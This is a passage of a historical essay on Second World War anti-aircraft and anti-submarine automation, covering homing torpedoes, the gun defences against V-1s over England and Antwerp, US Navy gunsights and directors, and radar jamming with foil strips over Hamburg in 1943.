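They did this partly with a depth switch. If the torpedo rose above about 40 feet, the switch cut out the vertical homing and the depth control took it back down. This protected ships, but it also spared U-boats on the surface. A rule also barred Allied aircrews from dropping homing torpedoes while working with surface ships that were hunting submarines. Even so, one of the torpedoes chased the British aircraft carrier HMS *Biter*.

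A torpedo that could follow a submerged submarine would have been useful to aircraft working with escorts, but the rule barred them from using it because of the risk to the escorts. Aircrews still decided whether to attack and where to drop the torpedo, and this was their last chance to identify the target.

Fandom's *Mark 24 mine* reproduces figures from a 1946 US Navy study. Aircraft dropped 340 of the torpedoes, 204 of them against submarines, and sank 37. The other 136 were probably dropped mostly on contacts that turned out not to be submarines. Thirty-seven sinkings from 204 torpedoes is a success rate of 18 per cent, although the article gives about 22 per cent. The rate for depth charges was 9 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the two weapons suited different situations. According to the Naval Submarine League, the torpedo accounted for about 15 per cent of the submarines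 sunk by air escorts and air patrols from May 1943 to the end of the war.

The Mark 27, a version of the same torpedo built for submarines to fire at escort ships, reversed the depth limit. A switch stopped it from homing when it went too deep, so that it would not attack the submarine that had launched it. American submarines fired 106 of them, and 33 hit, sinking 24 ships and damaging nine.

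## The defence against the V-1 flying bomb, 1944–1945

The SCR-584 radar, the M-9 director and the proximity fuze first worked together on a large scale in the summer of 1944, against the V-1, a small, pilotless German jet aircraft. It carried about 1,900 pounds of explosive and dived into the ground after flying a preset distance. Four landed in England on 13 June, a week after the Allied invasion of Normandy. The main attack on London began two days later, at a rate of about 100 bombs a day.

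### A target that could not dodge

The V-1 steered itself by feedback. *The Defense of Antwerp Against the V-1 Missile* (Backus, 1971) describes a magnetic compass and gyroscopes that sensed when the bomb drifted off course, and compressed-air servomechanisms that moved the rudder to correct it. The launch crew set the bomb's altitude before launch, and it held that altitude until its final dive.

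The M-9 assumed that its target would fly a steady course at a constant height, as the V-1 did. Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, including General Pile's guns, called V-1s the first targets of the war "that could not dodge" in *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (1948). Pile later wrote that "the obvious answer to the robot target" was a robot defence.

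The guns nevertheless did badly at first, because the V-1 was fast and low. It crossed the English coast at about 340 miles per hour, usually at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, which was too high and fast for the light guns and too low for the mobile heavy guns, which their crews turned by hand. To follow a V-1 passing directly overhead at 2,500 feet, a gun would have to swing through about 11 degrees every second, compared with 1.4 degrees for a bomber at 15,000 feet and 250 miles per hour. The Air Ministry had predicted a height of about 6,000 feet, although Hill had warned in February that a height between 2,000 and 3,000 feet would be very awkward for the guns.

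The V-1 was also hard to destroy. It had no crew to kill and no fuel lines in its wings. Backus records that some bombs returned to their course after shell bursts knocked them off it, and that others rolled over and righted themselves. *Defeat of Flying Bomb* (N.Z. Press Association, 1944) reports that Duncan Sandys, the minister in charge of the committee on countermeasures, reckoned a V-1 was eight times as hard to bring down as a bomber on a straight course. Small shells were nearly useless. Alexander, in *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, cites an estimate that the RAF's 20 mm guns fired 412,000 rounds and brought down seven bombs.

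Hitting a V-1 did not always help, because the bomb could still fall on the city. In the first day of the main attack, guns brought down 25 bombs without help from fighters, and 11 of those fell in built-up London. Two days later the guns inside the city stopped firing at V-1s.

### Guns and fighters in the same sky

Hill's original plan put the heavy guns in a belt on the North Downs, the hills south of London, with balloons behind them and fighters patrolling in front, over the Channel and the land near the coast. He and Pile placed the guns' radars in hollows to shield them from German jamming. The Germans never jammed the radars, and echoes from the surrounding ground made them less useful.

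The rules for firing changed with the weather. On very clear days the guns did not fire, so that fighters could hunt freely, and in bad weather only the guns operated. In between, a fighter could chase a bomb into the gun belt, and the gunners then had to stop firing. But fighters flew at about six miles a minute, so pilots entered the belt without noticing, and gunners concentrating on a bomb fired at pilots who were allowed to be there. Pilots and gunners began to distrust each other, and Hill feared that this friction would soon prevent any further improvement.

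On 10 July Hill decided to ban fighters from the belt. Pile proposed moving the guns on the coast back into the belt, which would give guns and fighters separate territories. Hill then asked Air Commodore Geoffrey Ambler, a textile manufacturer serving on his staff, to write an explanation for the pilots. While working on it, Ambler concluded that all the guns should move to the coast instead. Crews there would have a clearer view, their radars would pick up fewer ground echoes, and most of the bombs they hit would fall into the sea. They could also use proximity fuzes, which were too dangerous to fire over inland towns.

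The main objection was that a belt along the coast would split the fighters' area in two. Fighters had accounted for 883 of the 1,192 bombs brought down by then. However, Robert Watson-Watt, the radar pioneer, had independently reached the same conclusion as Ambler, and both Pile and the fighter commander supported the plan.

Hill ordered the move at a meeting on the afternoon of 13 July, the same day Ambler brought him the idea. He did not consult the Air Ministry, because crews were already building permanent gun emplacements on the Downs and he thought asking permission would take too long. He also rejected his superior's suggestion of a trial on a short stretch of coast. The move involved 23,000 men and women, and all the heavy guns were in action in their new positions by dawn on 17 July. The Air Staff told Hill that he should have asked first and would be personally responsible for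 the result.

Pile later wrote that his own staff had been considering a move to the coast, and Sandys claimed that he and Pile had pressed Hill to make it. Alexander searched the minutes of the relevant meetings and found no such proposal before 13 July, only Pile's suggestion of moving the guns the other way. Pile's technical officer may well have thought of the move, but the records support Hill and Ambler's account.

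### The exclusive firing zone

The new belt stretched from 10,000 yards out to sea to 5,000 yards inland. Fighters had to stay above 5,000 feet when crossing it, and other aircraft above 10,000 feet. Below 5,000 feet, the gunners could fire without first checking for fighters. A V-1 took only about 90 seconds to cross the belt, so a crew that hesitated for a few seconds could lose much of its chance to hit it.

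This largely freed the gun crews from identifying aircraft, but no machine took over the task. Instead, Hill had decided in advance, as in a barrage plan, how to treat anything flying low in that block of air. The risk fell on any friendly pilot who strayed into the zone. Pilots kept complaining of damage from the guns, and Hill suggested that their station commanders take the shell fragments to the nearest battery and discuss them. On his later visits, he heard instead about pilots who had flown too close.

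### Results over Britain

Hill's despatch gives these totals for the whole campaign. The percentages are shares of the bombs reported in each period.

| Period | Bombs reported | Brought down by fighters | Brought down by guns | Brought down by balloons | Reached the London area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June–15 July 1944 | 2,934 | 924 (31%) | 261 (9%) | 55 (2%) | 1,270 (43%) |
| 16 July–5 September 1944 | 3,791 | 847 (22%) | 1,198 (32%) | 176 (5%) | 1,070 (28%) |
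| 16 September 1944–14 January 1945 | 638 | 71 (11%) | 331 (52%) | 0 | 67 (11%) |
| 3–29 March 1945 | 125 | 4 (3%) | 87 (70%) | 0 | 13 (10%) |

The last column makes these figures more trustworthy than most wartime claims, because bombs that landed in London were easy to count without relying on gunners' or pilots' reports. Between the first two periods the guns' share rose by 23 percentage points, but the share brought down by all the defences rose by only 16 (from 42 to 59 per cent, with the difference calculated before rounding). The guns on the coast probably destroyed some bombs that fighters would otherwise have caught.

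The guns improved steadily after the move. By Alexander's account, the share of engaged bombs that they destroyed rose over the following weeks from 10 per cent to 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and finally 74 per cent. These percentages are higher than those in the table because they leave out bombs that never entered the gun belt, including those that fighters shot down over the sea. On 28 August, for example, 97 bombs approached England. Fighters shot down 13 over the sea, and the guns brought down 65 of the remaining 84, or 77 per cent. Only four reached London.

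### How many guns had the American equipment?

By one published count, the "automated guns" destroyed 343 V-1s from 18 June to 17 July, or 10 per cent of the attack, and 1,286 from 17 July to 31 August, or 34 per cent. Both figures slightly exceed Hill's totals for every gun in Britain over almost the same periods. They must therefore include light guns and many British guns with British radar and mechanical predictors, so they do not measure what the American equipment achieved.

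Only some of the guns had that equipment. Hill had hoped to start the campaign with 128 American 90 mm guns with SCR-584s and electrical predictors. The radars and predictors began to arrive only in late June, and crews needed intensive training before they could use many of them. In *Flying Bomb Attacks*, an Otago Daily Times report of October 1944, Sandys says American batteries supplied about one-eighth of the heavy guns along the south coast. Pile put the number of American batteries at 20. At four guns each, they had 80 guns, close to one-eighth of the roughly 600 heavy guns that moved to the coast.

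Some British batteries also received American equipment, so the true proportion was higher than one-eighth and probably grew during August. Pile's despatch in The London Gazette records that his command first used automatic radar tracking in action during this campaign, with the SCR-584. Hill believed that the new radars and predictors contributed "very largely" to the guns' success, but he did not record how many guns used them or compare the results of batteries with and without them.

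### Why the guns improved

In the first week after the guns moved to the coast, 204 of the 473 bombs that came within reach of the defences got to London, a worse result than in the last week before the move. Although the guns were already free to fire, their success rate had risen only from 10 to 17 per cent. It later rose to 74 per cent with no change in the guns' position or firing rules.

The move made much of that later rise possible, but could not have produced it by itself. On the coast, crews could use proximity fuzes, their radars worked better, and they could practise whenever they were not in action. Under the old rules, they had often sat idle while fighters were overhead.

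In the same weeks, Pile also replaced the mobile heavy guns with static ones, which had electric drives and better fuze-setters. Static guns normally needed concrete foundations, but his engineers devised a steel platform that saved weeks of building. The number of heavy guns deployed against V-1s grew from 363 in late June to 800 in mid-August, 208 of them near the Thames estuary. Engineers from MIT's Radiation Laboratory, including some of the SCR-584's designers, also travelled from battery to battery adjusting the radars and training crews. They helped make the automatic equipment effective, but an ordinary army unit could not count on such help.

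Suppose, as a rough approximation, that each shell had the same small chance of destroying a bomb, regardless of the others. For the belt's success rate to rise from 10 to 74 per cent, the number of shells fired at each bomb multiplied by each shell's chance of destroying it would have to rise about thirteenfold. Alexander reports that the static 3.7-inch guns came to need 100 to 150 rounds per bomb, compared with 600 with the older fuzes and radars. If each shell was therefore four to six times as effective, the rest of the gain would have come from firing two or three times as many shells at each bomb. More guns, faster loading and freedom to fire could all have contributed to this increase.

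The proximity fuze probably explains much of the improvement per shell. Alexander cites a wartime estimate that it was seven times as lethal to V-1s as the time fuze it replaced. The number of rounds fired per bomb destroyed fell by a smaller factor, perhaps because many shells still had the older fuze. It would therefore be wrong to credit radar with a separate large gain. The fuze and the radar also depended on each other, since a shell had to pass close to the bomb for the fuze to work.

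The autumn attacks partly test how much the firing zone mattered. By then the Germans had lost their launch sites in France, and Heinkel bombers released V-1s over the North Sea at night. Many came in at only about 1,000 feet. Hill also had to restrict the guns' fire to protect returning British bombers. Of the 576 bombs that got past the fighters and ships at sea, anti-aircraft fire still brought down 321, or 56 per cent. Good equipment and experienced crews could evidently achieve a lot without complete freedom to fire, although the lighter attacks made their job easier.

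The guns could protect only the areas where commanders had placed them. On Christmas Eve 1944, about 50 Heinkels launched V-1s towards Manchester from north of the gun belt. Thirty bombs crossed the coast, and the defences stopped none. Only one reached the city, because the rest were inaccurate.

### Antwerp

Germany began firing V-1s at Antwerp in October 1944. The Belgian port was vital to the Allied advance, and American and British anti-aircraft units defended it until the attacks ended on 30 March 1945. At its peak, the American deployment had twelve heavy gun battalions of 16 guns each. Because every American heavy battery had an SCR-584 and an M-9, Antwerp is a better test of the equipment than the mixed force on the English coast.

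No fighters took part in the defence. Brucker (1947), in *Operations of the Air Defense Division, SHAEF, 1944-45*, recalls that air force commanders objected to closing the airspace around the guns. The chief of staff at Allied headquarters overruled them and let the gunners fire without restriction, because he considered Antwerp the most important single area in Europe. Until 27 December the guns were there only to stop V-1s and did not engage aircraft. Crews could also recognise a V-1 by its steady course, noise and flaming exhaust, and their radars could send a coded challenge that only a friendly aircraft would answer. Backus found no recorded case of the guns firing on friendly aircraft, though he did not take this as proof that it never happened.

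People still had a lot to do, and little time. Observers and long-range radars gave four to nine minutes' warning, and operations rooms sorted their reports and passed them to the batteries. An SCR-584 typically detected a V-1 at about 25,000 yards, some 75 seconds before it came within range of the guns. To hit the bomb at maximum range, the crew had to fire before it reached that range, which left them less than a minute to prepare. Radar crews changed positions every half hour because the work was tiring.

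The defenders detected 4,883 V-1s and judged that 2,759 were heading for the protected area, which eventually became a circle with a radius of 7,000 yards around the docks. They fired at 2,523 of these and destroyed 1,766, or 70 per cent. Only 211 bombs fell inside the area. Brucker also found that few bombs got through, though his figures differ. He counted 2,356 destroyed and 289 landing within three miles of the docks.

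The guns were only partly responsible for that. If 1,766 of the 2,759 threatening bombs were destroyed and 211 fell in the area, nearly 800 others must have missed it without being shot down. About one in five of the threatening bombs that survived the guns therefore hit the area. If the destroyed bombs would have been equally inaccurate, the guns prevented about 375 hits, which still cut the total by almost two-thirds.

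The type of target made a great difference. Backus compared Antwerp with two defences that used similar equipment against piloted aircraft late in the war. The defenders destroyed 26 to 30 per cent of the attackers at Okinawa and 25 per cent at the Remagen bridgehead on the Rhine. Conditions were not identical, but the contrast is a strong reason not to use results against V-1s to predict how well the same machines would do against piloted aircraft.

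Antwerp also gives some evidence about the fuze, because the guns there had the radar and director from the start but received proximity fuzes only in January 1945. Brucker attributes the delay to the danger to people on the ground, which led the army to order a version that destroyed itself sooner. Backus also mentions the fear that the Germans would recover one. In the two months after the fuzes arrived, the number of 90 mm shells fired for each bomb destroyed fell sharply. In the last nine days of the attack, the guns destroyed 96 of 98 threatening bombs by Backus's count, or 87 of 91 by Brucker's. However, the crews had months of practice by then, and the defence had also recovered guns it had lent to the front during the Battle of the Bulge.

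The V-1 could not evade gunfire, but the Germans could change the direction of attack by launching from other sites. The attacks on Antwerp came first from the south-east, then mainly from the north-east from mid-December, and also from the north from late January. When the north-eastern attacks began, moving guns into position took 18 hours. Of the 211 bombs that landed in the protected area, 36 were among the first from a new direction and met no fire. Germany also had the V-2 rocket, which the defences of London and Antwerp could not stop once it was in the air.

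## Fire control in the United States Navy, 1941–1945

The army's automatic guns did best against the V-1, which flew a straight course. The US Navy had to stop pilots who manoeuvred and attacked its ships at close range, and it relied much more on sailors who tracked aircraft by hand. In December 1940 a board under Rear Admiral Ernest King called the lack of close-range anti-aircraft guns the most serious weakness in the fleet's readiness for war. The Bureau of Ordnance, which bought the navy's guns and fire control equipment, had good directors for heavy guns but none for machine guns.

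Three established contractors, Ford Instrument, General Electric and Arma, were working on machine-gun directors, but their designs were heavy and complicated. William Blandy, who became head of the bureau in February 1941, complained that their engineers could think only of a "complete solution" that would hit any aircraft from any direction. He wanted something quickly for the simpler job of stopping a dive bomber that was attacking the ship itself.

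### The Mark 14 gunsight

Charles Stark Draper, an aeronautical engineer at MIT, was already developing a suitable sight with Sperry. The bureau's officers first saw it in May 1941, then ordered twelve trial models in June and 2,500 sights in October. By its own count, the U.S. Navy bought about 90,000 of these Mark 14 sights during the war. Sailors called the sight "Doc's Shoebox", according to a later U.S. Navy history article.

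Most of the sights went on the 20 mm Oerlikon, a gun that one man could swing by hand and that needed no power supply. The gunner looked through the sight and had to keep an aiming mark on the aircraft. The sight contained two gyroscopes, one for sideways movement and one for up and down. A spinning gyroscope resists turning, so the faster the gunner swung the gun, the harder the gyroscope pushed back. The sight used this push to tilt a mirror, which shifted the aiming mark in the opposite direction to the swing. To keep the mark on the aircraft, the gunner had to point the barrel ahead of it, and this angle was the lead.

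As in the Kerrison predictor, the lead was the line of sight's rate of turn multiplied by the time of flight, and someone had to estimate the range by eye and set it by hand.

An invented example shows why this shortcut suited Blandy's problem. An aircraft crosses in front of the gun at 100 yards a second, 1,000 yards away, and a shell takes 1.5 seconds to reach it. The line of sight turns at about 5.7 degrees a second, so the correct lead is about 8.6 degrees, or 150 yards. If the range setting is too long and the sight assumes a flight time of 2 seconds, the shells pass 50 yards ahead of the aircraft. If the aircraft instead heads for the ship at the same speed and distance, on a line that would pass 50 yards from the gun, the line of sight turns at only about 0.3 degrees a second. The correct lead is then 7.5 yards, and the same mistake puts the shells off by 2.5 yards.

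The sight took over prediction, leaving the gunner to track the aircraft and fire. Unlike the operators of Sperry's early predictors, who matched marks on dials, he could see his target.

### Moving the sight off the gun

The 40 mm Bofors was too heavy to swing by hand, and its blast, smoke and vibration made it a poor place to mount a delicate sight. The Mark 51 director therefore put a Mark 14 sight on a separate stand. One sailor turned the director by hand to follow the aircraft, and a servomechanism made the gun follow the sight.

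A simple servomechanism has a fault called velocity lag. It drives the gun only when the gun is out of line, so the gun has to stay slightly behind a moving target to keep turning. If each degree of error makes the gun turn at 10 degrees a second, a gun following a target that moves at that rate will always be one degree behind. At 2,000 yards this is a miss of about 35 yards. Gordon Brown and Jay Forrester at MIT added a correction that removed the lag. They tested it in the spring of 1941 with one of Draper's sights and an army 37 mm gun. The gun fired live shells over Massachusetts Bay while an operator several metres away tracked an aeroplane.

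The U.S. Navy reported that guns directed by the Mark 51 shot down more aircraft than those under any other fire control equipment in the fleet. It gave no total for these guns, but its counts by gun type show how important the light guns became. The percentages below are shares of all aircraft credited to a particular type of gun.

| Period | 5-inch | 40 mm | 20 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 (including Pearl Harbor) | 24% | 1% | 35% |
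| 1943 | 31% | 23% | 33% |
| 1944 | 31% | 40% | 26% |
| 1945 (to August) | 32% | 40% | 25% |
| Whole war | 31% | 33% | 27% |

These shares do not measure how good the sights were. By NavWeaps' figures, the 20 mm gun's share peaked at 48 per cent in the second half of 1942, before the Mark 14 was in wide use. As the sight spread through the fleet between 1942 and 1944, the number of 20 mm rounds fired per aircraft rose about fivefold. The factors that made the 5-inch guns look worse in 1944, such as more guns firing at each target, probably apply here too. The navy also had more than 13,000 Mark 51s, which partly explains the Mark 51's record.

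### Adding radar to the Mark 37

The Mark 37 was the navy's main director for 5-inch guns, and the navy eventually installed more than 600 with radar. Engineers had designed the director for telescopes and range finders and added radar later. Operators followed the target by hand and measured its range by lining up a marker with the radar echo on a screen. Like the army's crews, they often had to switch to telescopes when aircraft flew low or close together.

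At the first trial, aboard the destroyer *Roe* in September 1941, the shooting was wild. Samuel Caldwell, who observed the trial for the NDRC, blamed an untrained crew, while the ship's gunnery officer thought the computer had failed to reach a solution. The combination later worked fairly well against high aircraft on straight courses and much less well against fast attackers close to the ship. Hand-operated radar was good enough against slower targets, and the battleship *Washington* used it to sink the Japanese battleship *Kirishima* off Guadalcanal in November 1942.

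The navy also wanted blind firing, in which the crew aims by radar alone at aircraft they cannot see. The Radiation Laboratory built a radar for a new Ford Instrument director, but the bureau cancelled it when the director proved inadequate. Projects at General Electric and Arma also failed. The bureau sponsored 27 designs for fire control radars during the war, of which seven saw action and three became widely available.

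Two small directors capable of blind firing, the Mark 57 and Mark 63, did not reach the fleet until early 1945. Sailors still turned them by hand, using radar to see where to point them. The U.S. Navy's *Anti-Suicide Action Summary* (1945) counts about 190 Mark 57s and 300 Mark 63s in service that August.

### Why the navy automated more slowly than the army

The army could send an SCR-584 radar into the field on wheels, but the navy could install a large director only while building a ship or giving it a major refit. A ship also rolls and pitches, so its fire control has to correct for the movement of the gun as well as the target. The Mark 14 gunsight spread quickly because it was used on the Oerlikon, a gun that sailors could bolt almost anywhere on deck.

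Sperry Gyroscope, which supplied the army, and Ford Instrument, which supplied the navy, belonged to the same parent company, but the services had told them to keep their work secret from each other. In early 1941 Warren Weaver thought Sperry was paying an outsider to repeat something Ford had done several years before.

Ivan Getting of the Radiation Laboratory gave a third reason in December 1943. The bureau did the overall engineering of a radar-controlled director and left the details to a company that did not know the whole problem. Nobody was responsible for making the radar and computer work as one machine. That lack of responsibility cannot be the full explanation, because nobody was formally responsible for connecting the SCR-584 to the M-9 either. But the engineers on that project visited each other and compared designs, while the navy's contractors were reluctant to discuss their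 designs in front of competitors.

Getting's answer was the Mark 56, a director that the Radiation Laboratory would design as a whole and supervise through production. Its radar would search for an aircraft and then track it automatically. Work began in 1943, and the first full test with guns took place in December 1944. The bureau gave priority to equipment it could deliver soon, so the Mark 56 came low on its list. Admiral King, by now head of the navy, helped speed up the contracts, but he also caused more delay by insisting that sailors be able to track by eye. Earlier automatic radars had frustrated the fleet.

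### What suicide attacks changed

In October 1944 Japanese pilots began deliberately crashing into ships. Until then, anti-aircraft fire could succeed without shooting anything down, if it made a pilot turn away or spoiled his aim. A suicide pilot would keep coming unless the guns destroyed his aircraft or damaged it too badly to steer. The U.S. Navy estimated that 1,192 suicide aircraft came within range of its ships between October 1944 and the end of the war, and that the guns shot down 878 and the other 314 hit ships. The suicide attacks had a success rate of 26 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for other aircraft, though many of the others were only scouting or harassing the fleet.

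Light guns made most of the kills in the first four months of suicide attacks. *Own and Enemy Successes*, a chapter of the U.S. Navy's April 1945 report on the attacks, attributes 50 per cent of the kills in actions with suicide attacks to 40 mm guns, 27 per cent to 20 mm guns and about 19 per cent to 5-inch guns. But nearly all the suicide aircraft that the guns stopped crashed dangerously close to ships, and 53 of them still caused damage. A 5-inch shell could bring an aircraft down at a safer distance if the crew fired early enough. In the Philippines, ships opened fire at an average of 4,400 yards, a distance that an aircraft flying at 300 miles per hour covers in 30 seconds. Opening fire at 12,000 yards would have given the gunners 82 seconds.

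Some ships used a Mark 51 or another small director to control their 5-inch guns when an aircraft surprised them at close range. The Mark 51's errors were about 15 to 20 thousandths of the range. At 1,500 yards that is 70 to 90 feet, close enough for the newest proximity fuzes to go off. These fuzes needed no setting, so a crude hand-operated director was good enough. Navy analysts estimated that a suicide aircraft fired on inside 4,000 yards was less than a third as likely to survive when the small director controlled the guns as when the main one did.

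Captains were often reluctant to use this method, because their most experienced people worked at the main director. Opinion in the fleet was divided on whether they were right. According to the U.S. Navy, many crews found the small directors faster but complained that blast and smoke from the guns disturbed them. In July 1945 an experimental force under Vice Admiral Willis Lee began testing both methods, and its preliminary results indicated that a well-trained crew could also get hits quickly with a Mark 37. The small director's main advantage may therefore have been that a less practised crew could use it.

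Japan also built a rocket-powered suicide craft that the Americans called the Baka. A bomber carried it towards the fleet, and its pilot steered it into a ship at up to about 600 miles per hour. It would be in range of the 40 mm guns for only 13 seconds, and each time it fired a rocket, the change in speed would throw off the directors' predictions. The U.S. Navy called it a guided missile with "the best possible control--a human being". But only four of the 13 used against ships hit their targets. The Baka was hard to steer at high speed, and American fighters shot down many of the slow bombers that carried it.

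### Combat information centres

Radar helped the fleet most by giving people time to act. At Okinawa in 1945, the navy stationed destroyers with radar 40 to 60 miles from its transports, to give warning and direct fighters. In a room called the combat information centre, sailors plotted information from radars, lookouts and other ships for the officers who made decisions.

One of the main displays was a round screen that showed radar echoes as a map. The U.S. Navy's *Radar Bulletin No. 6 (RADSIX) CIC Manual* warns that it could show only one radar's view at a time and only the present moment. Plotting an aircraft's successive positions made up for the second limit by showing where it had come from and how fast it was moving. The centre could then send fighters to meet it or tell the gun directors where to look.

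In the U.S. Navy's analysis of raids on its fast carriers, 26 per cent of the attackers got through when equal numbers of fighters met a raid 10 miles from the ships, but only 3 per cent did when the fighters met it at 40 miles. Some suicide pilots were hard to intercept early because they followed American aircraft home, and the identification signals from those aircraft hid them on radar. Officers therefore assigned routes to returning aircraft, and destroyer crews inspected them by eye.

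The centres could also become overloaded. One destroyer could track and intercept no more than two raids at once, and it could engage only one with its guns. Isolated pickets suffered badly at Okinawa. The fast carriers posted destroyers together in groups of at least one full division, usually under the commander who had trained them. Two of these destroyers were damaged on picket duty, but none were lost. These groups were also stronger and better equipped, so organisation alone does not explain the difference.

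People still decided whether to fire. Instructions from the U.S. Pacific Fleet allowed crews to fire light automatic guns only at targets they could see, except that they could use radar to fire 40 mm guns at an attacking aircraft within a set range.

### Getting's case for removing operators

In April 1945, the worst month of suicide attacks, Ivan Getting sent his letter about the failings of human operators to Admiral Julius Furer, the navy's coordinator of research and development. He wanted the Mark 56 to have the highest priority. The navy's experience supports some of his four complaints better than others.

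Operators did guess wrongly, most obviously about range. The navy already had a remedy that kept the operator, the Mark 52 director, which was a Mark 51 with a small radar that measured only range. The fleet received about 500 of them from late 1943.

There is also some evidence of what Getting called "battle fever". The captain of the escort carrier *Kitkun Bay* reported that many guns seemed to be firing at the bursts of 5-inch shells instead of at the aircraft. Crews of 20 mm guns had to be told to hold fire until an attacker was within 1,500 yards, so they would not run out of ammunition at the critical moment. Automatic tracking could have kept the guns on the right aircraft, but someone would still have had to choose the target and decide when to fire.

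Getting was right that a servomechanism reacts faster than a person, but one fast component did not make the whole system fast. Crews on many ships found that, in a surprise attack, one sailor with a simple sight got the guns firing sooner than the Mark 37 and its operators did.

Getting's complaint that people could not use all the data was his strongest, since radar operators on the Mark 37 had more to follow than they could manage. But much of that burden came from designing the radar and computer separately, as had happened with the army's radar and director. Getting himself had blamed separate design in 1943. The operators' overload is therefore a better argument for designing radar and computer together, as he did in the Mark 56, than for removing the operators.

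He also told Furer that the navy was "an order of magnitude behind" the army in heavy anti-aircraft fire control and radar. Results at Okinawa do not show a gap that large. U.S. Navy ships there shot down 21 per cent of the non-suicide aircraft they fired at, while defences equipped like Antwerp's destroyed 26 to 30 per cent of their attackers. The targets and methods of counting differed, so the comparison is rough. The Mark 56, which might have done better, did not reach the fleet until 1947.

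## Jamming and friendly fire: Hamburg and Sicily, July 1943

Germany had also delegated much of its air defence to machines. On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers made most of its radar useless over Hamburg by creating false echoes that the defenders could not tell from aircraft. Thirteen days earlier, Allied gunners off Sicily had shot down their own troop-carrying aircraft because they could not tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

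### Germany's radars, guns and night fighters

The main German tracking radar, the Würzburg, entered service in 1940, and German factories built more than 4,000 of them. Later versions found a target's direction with a rotating beam, as the SCR-584 did, but operators still kept the aerial on the target by hand. According to Defense Media Network, Würzburgs guided searchlights, anti-aircraft guns and night fighters. Readings for the guns went to predictors such as the Kommandogerät 40, which had 16 motors.

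Night fighters worked in a grid of boxes covering the approaches to Germany. In each box, a ground controller tracked a bomber by radar and directed a fighter towards it by radio. The fighter's crew then closed in using their own small radar, the Lichtenstein.

By mid-1943 Germany had therefore mechanised roughly the same steps of the engagement chain as Britain. It never got a proximity fuze into service, so its gunners still relied on time fuzes, and a tracking error spoiled both the aim and the timing of the burst. Germany was also vulnerable because its Lichtenstein radar used the same range of frequencies as the Würzburg, according to the Government of Canada's *The Bomber War*, part of an official air force history. A British countermeasure that worked against one would probably work against the other.

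### How foil strips imitated aircraft

In February 1942 British paratroopers raided a radar site at Bruneval, on the French coast, and brought back parts of a Würzburg. The radar worked at about 560 MHz, a wavelength of about 54 centimetres. A metal strip half a wavelength long resonates with the radar's pulse and sends much of it back. The foil strips that British crews dropped over Hamburg were about that length, 10½ inches. They were made of aluminium backed with black paper and code-named Window.

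A strip hanging at a random angle reflects, on average, about as much as a surface with an area of 0.15 times the wavelength squared, or about 0.04 square metres for the Würzburg. If a bomber reflects as much as a surface of 40 square metres (an invented figure), about 1,000 strips will match its echo. The Würzburg's pulse lasted two millionths of a second, so echoes from objects less than about 330 yards apart in range merged. A bomber inside a cloud of strips still reflected the pulse, but the operator could not separate its echo from those of the strips.

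A predictor made such mistakes much worse. Suppose an operator tracking a bomber mistakenly shifts to foil 300 yards behind it in the four seconds between two readings. The aircraft's measured speed will be 75 yards a second too low. If the shell takes 20 seconds to arrive, it will burst about 1,800 yards behind the bomber, even if the predictor's calculations are correct. Automatic tracking would not necessarily have helped, because a servomechanism can follow a foil cloud's echo as accurately as an aircraft's.

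### What happened over Hamburg

Hundreds of guns and searchlights defended Hamburg. *New Zealanders with the Royal Air Force (Vol. II)*, an official history, records that ground controllers told night-fighter pilots that they could not help them. Searchlights waved aimlessly, and gunners gave up predicted fire for a barrage, as London's gunners had done in 1940 when they could not track bombers. In four raids over little more than a week, the RAF lost 87 bombers in 3,095 sorties. According to the history, these raids and American daylight attacks killed between 40,000 and 50,000 people in Hamburg.

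The table compares these losses with those of other raids in 1943. All the figures except those for Hamburg in July come from the Canadian official history. Those for February and the Ruhr are in one chapter of the Government of Canada's *The Bomber War*, those for Berlin in March are in another, and those for Berlin in August and September are in the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*. For the first Hamburg raid, *Operation Gomorrah is launched*, an account on a history website, gives 12 bombers lost out of 791. Subtracting these numbers from the totals for all four raids gives the figure for the next three.

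| Raids in 1943 | Foil used? | Bombers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, February | No | 6.1% |
| Ruhr and Rhineland, March–July | Mostly no | 4.7% |
| Berlin, 27 March | No | 2.3% |
| Berlin, 29 March | No | 6.4% |
| Hamburg, 24 July | Yes | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, next three raids | Yes | 3.3% |
| Berlin, 31 August | Yes | 7.6% |
| Berlin, 3 September | Yes | 6.3% |

At the loss rate of the Ruhr campaign, Bomber Command would have lost about 147 bombers in the four Hamburg raids, 60 more than it did. Hamburg was near the coast and easier to reach than many targets, so foil may not explain the whole difference. But the loss rate was also much lower than in the February raid on the same city, and accounts of confusion among controllers and searchlight crews give a clear reason for the drop.

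The RAF had held foil back for more than a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah*. Its leaders feared that Germany would copy the idea and use it against British radar, much as the Allies later feared losing the secret of the proximity fuze. If the RAF had used foil in the Ruhr campaign and it had cut losses to the Hamburg rate of 2.8 per cent, about 275 of the 673 bombers lost there would have returned. That estimate is probably too high, because the Germans would have started adapting sooner.

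### How the Germans adapted

Loss rates rose after the first Hamburg raid, although severe thunderstorms during the last raid may have contributed. By the end of August, foil no longer kept losses over Berlin below their March level.

The quickest remedy was to rely less on radar. On the night of 3 July, three weeks before Hamburg, Major Hajo Herrmann had tested single-engined fighters without radar. Their pilots looked for bombers by eye over the target, against the light of fires and searchlights, a method called Wild Boar. Crews of radar-equipped fighters also used it over Berlin in August. "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night," one radar operator recalled. His crew saw about twenty bombers in a short time and shot down two. German aircraft also dropped flares above the bombers to light them up.

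Fighters without radar also evaded Boozer, a receiver on some British bombers that warned the crew when a German radar was pointing at them. But Wild Boar pilots had to avoid their own side's anti-aircraft fire, and the Germans gave the method up in 1944 after mounting losses and bad weather.

Other changes still relied on both people and radar. Controllers stopped trying to guide each fighter to a particular bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on where the whole bomber stream was going. Fighter crews searched for targets once they reached the stream. Foil hid only the aircraft inside the cloud, and stragglers outside it suffered most over Berlin. Night fighters later received a new Lichtenstein radar with a much longer wavelength, and foil strips cut for the Würzburg hardly affected it.

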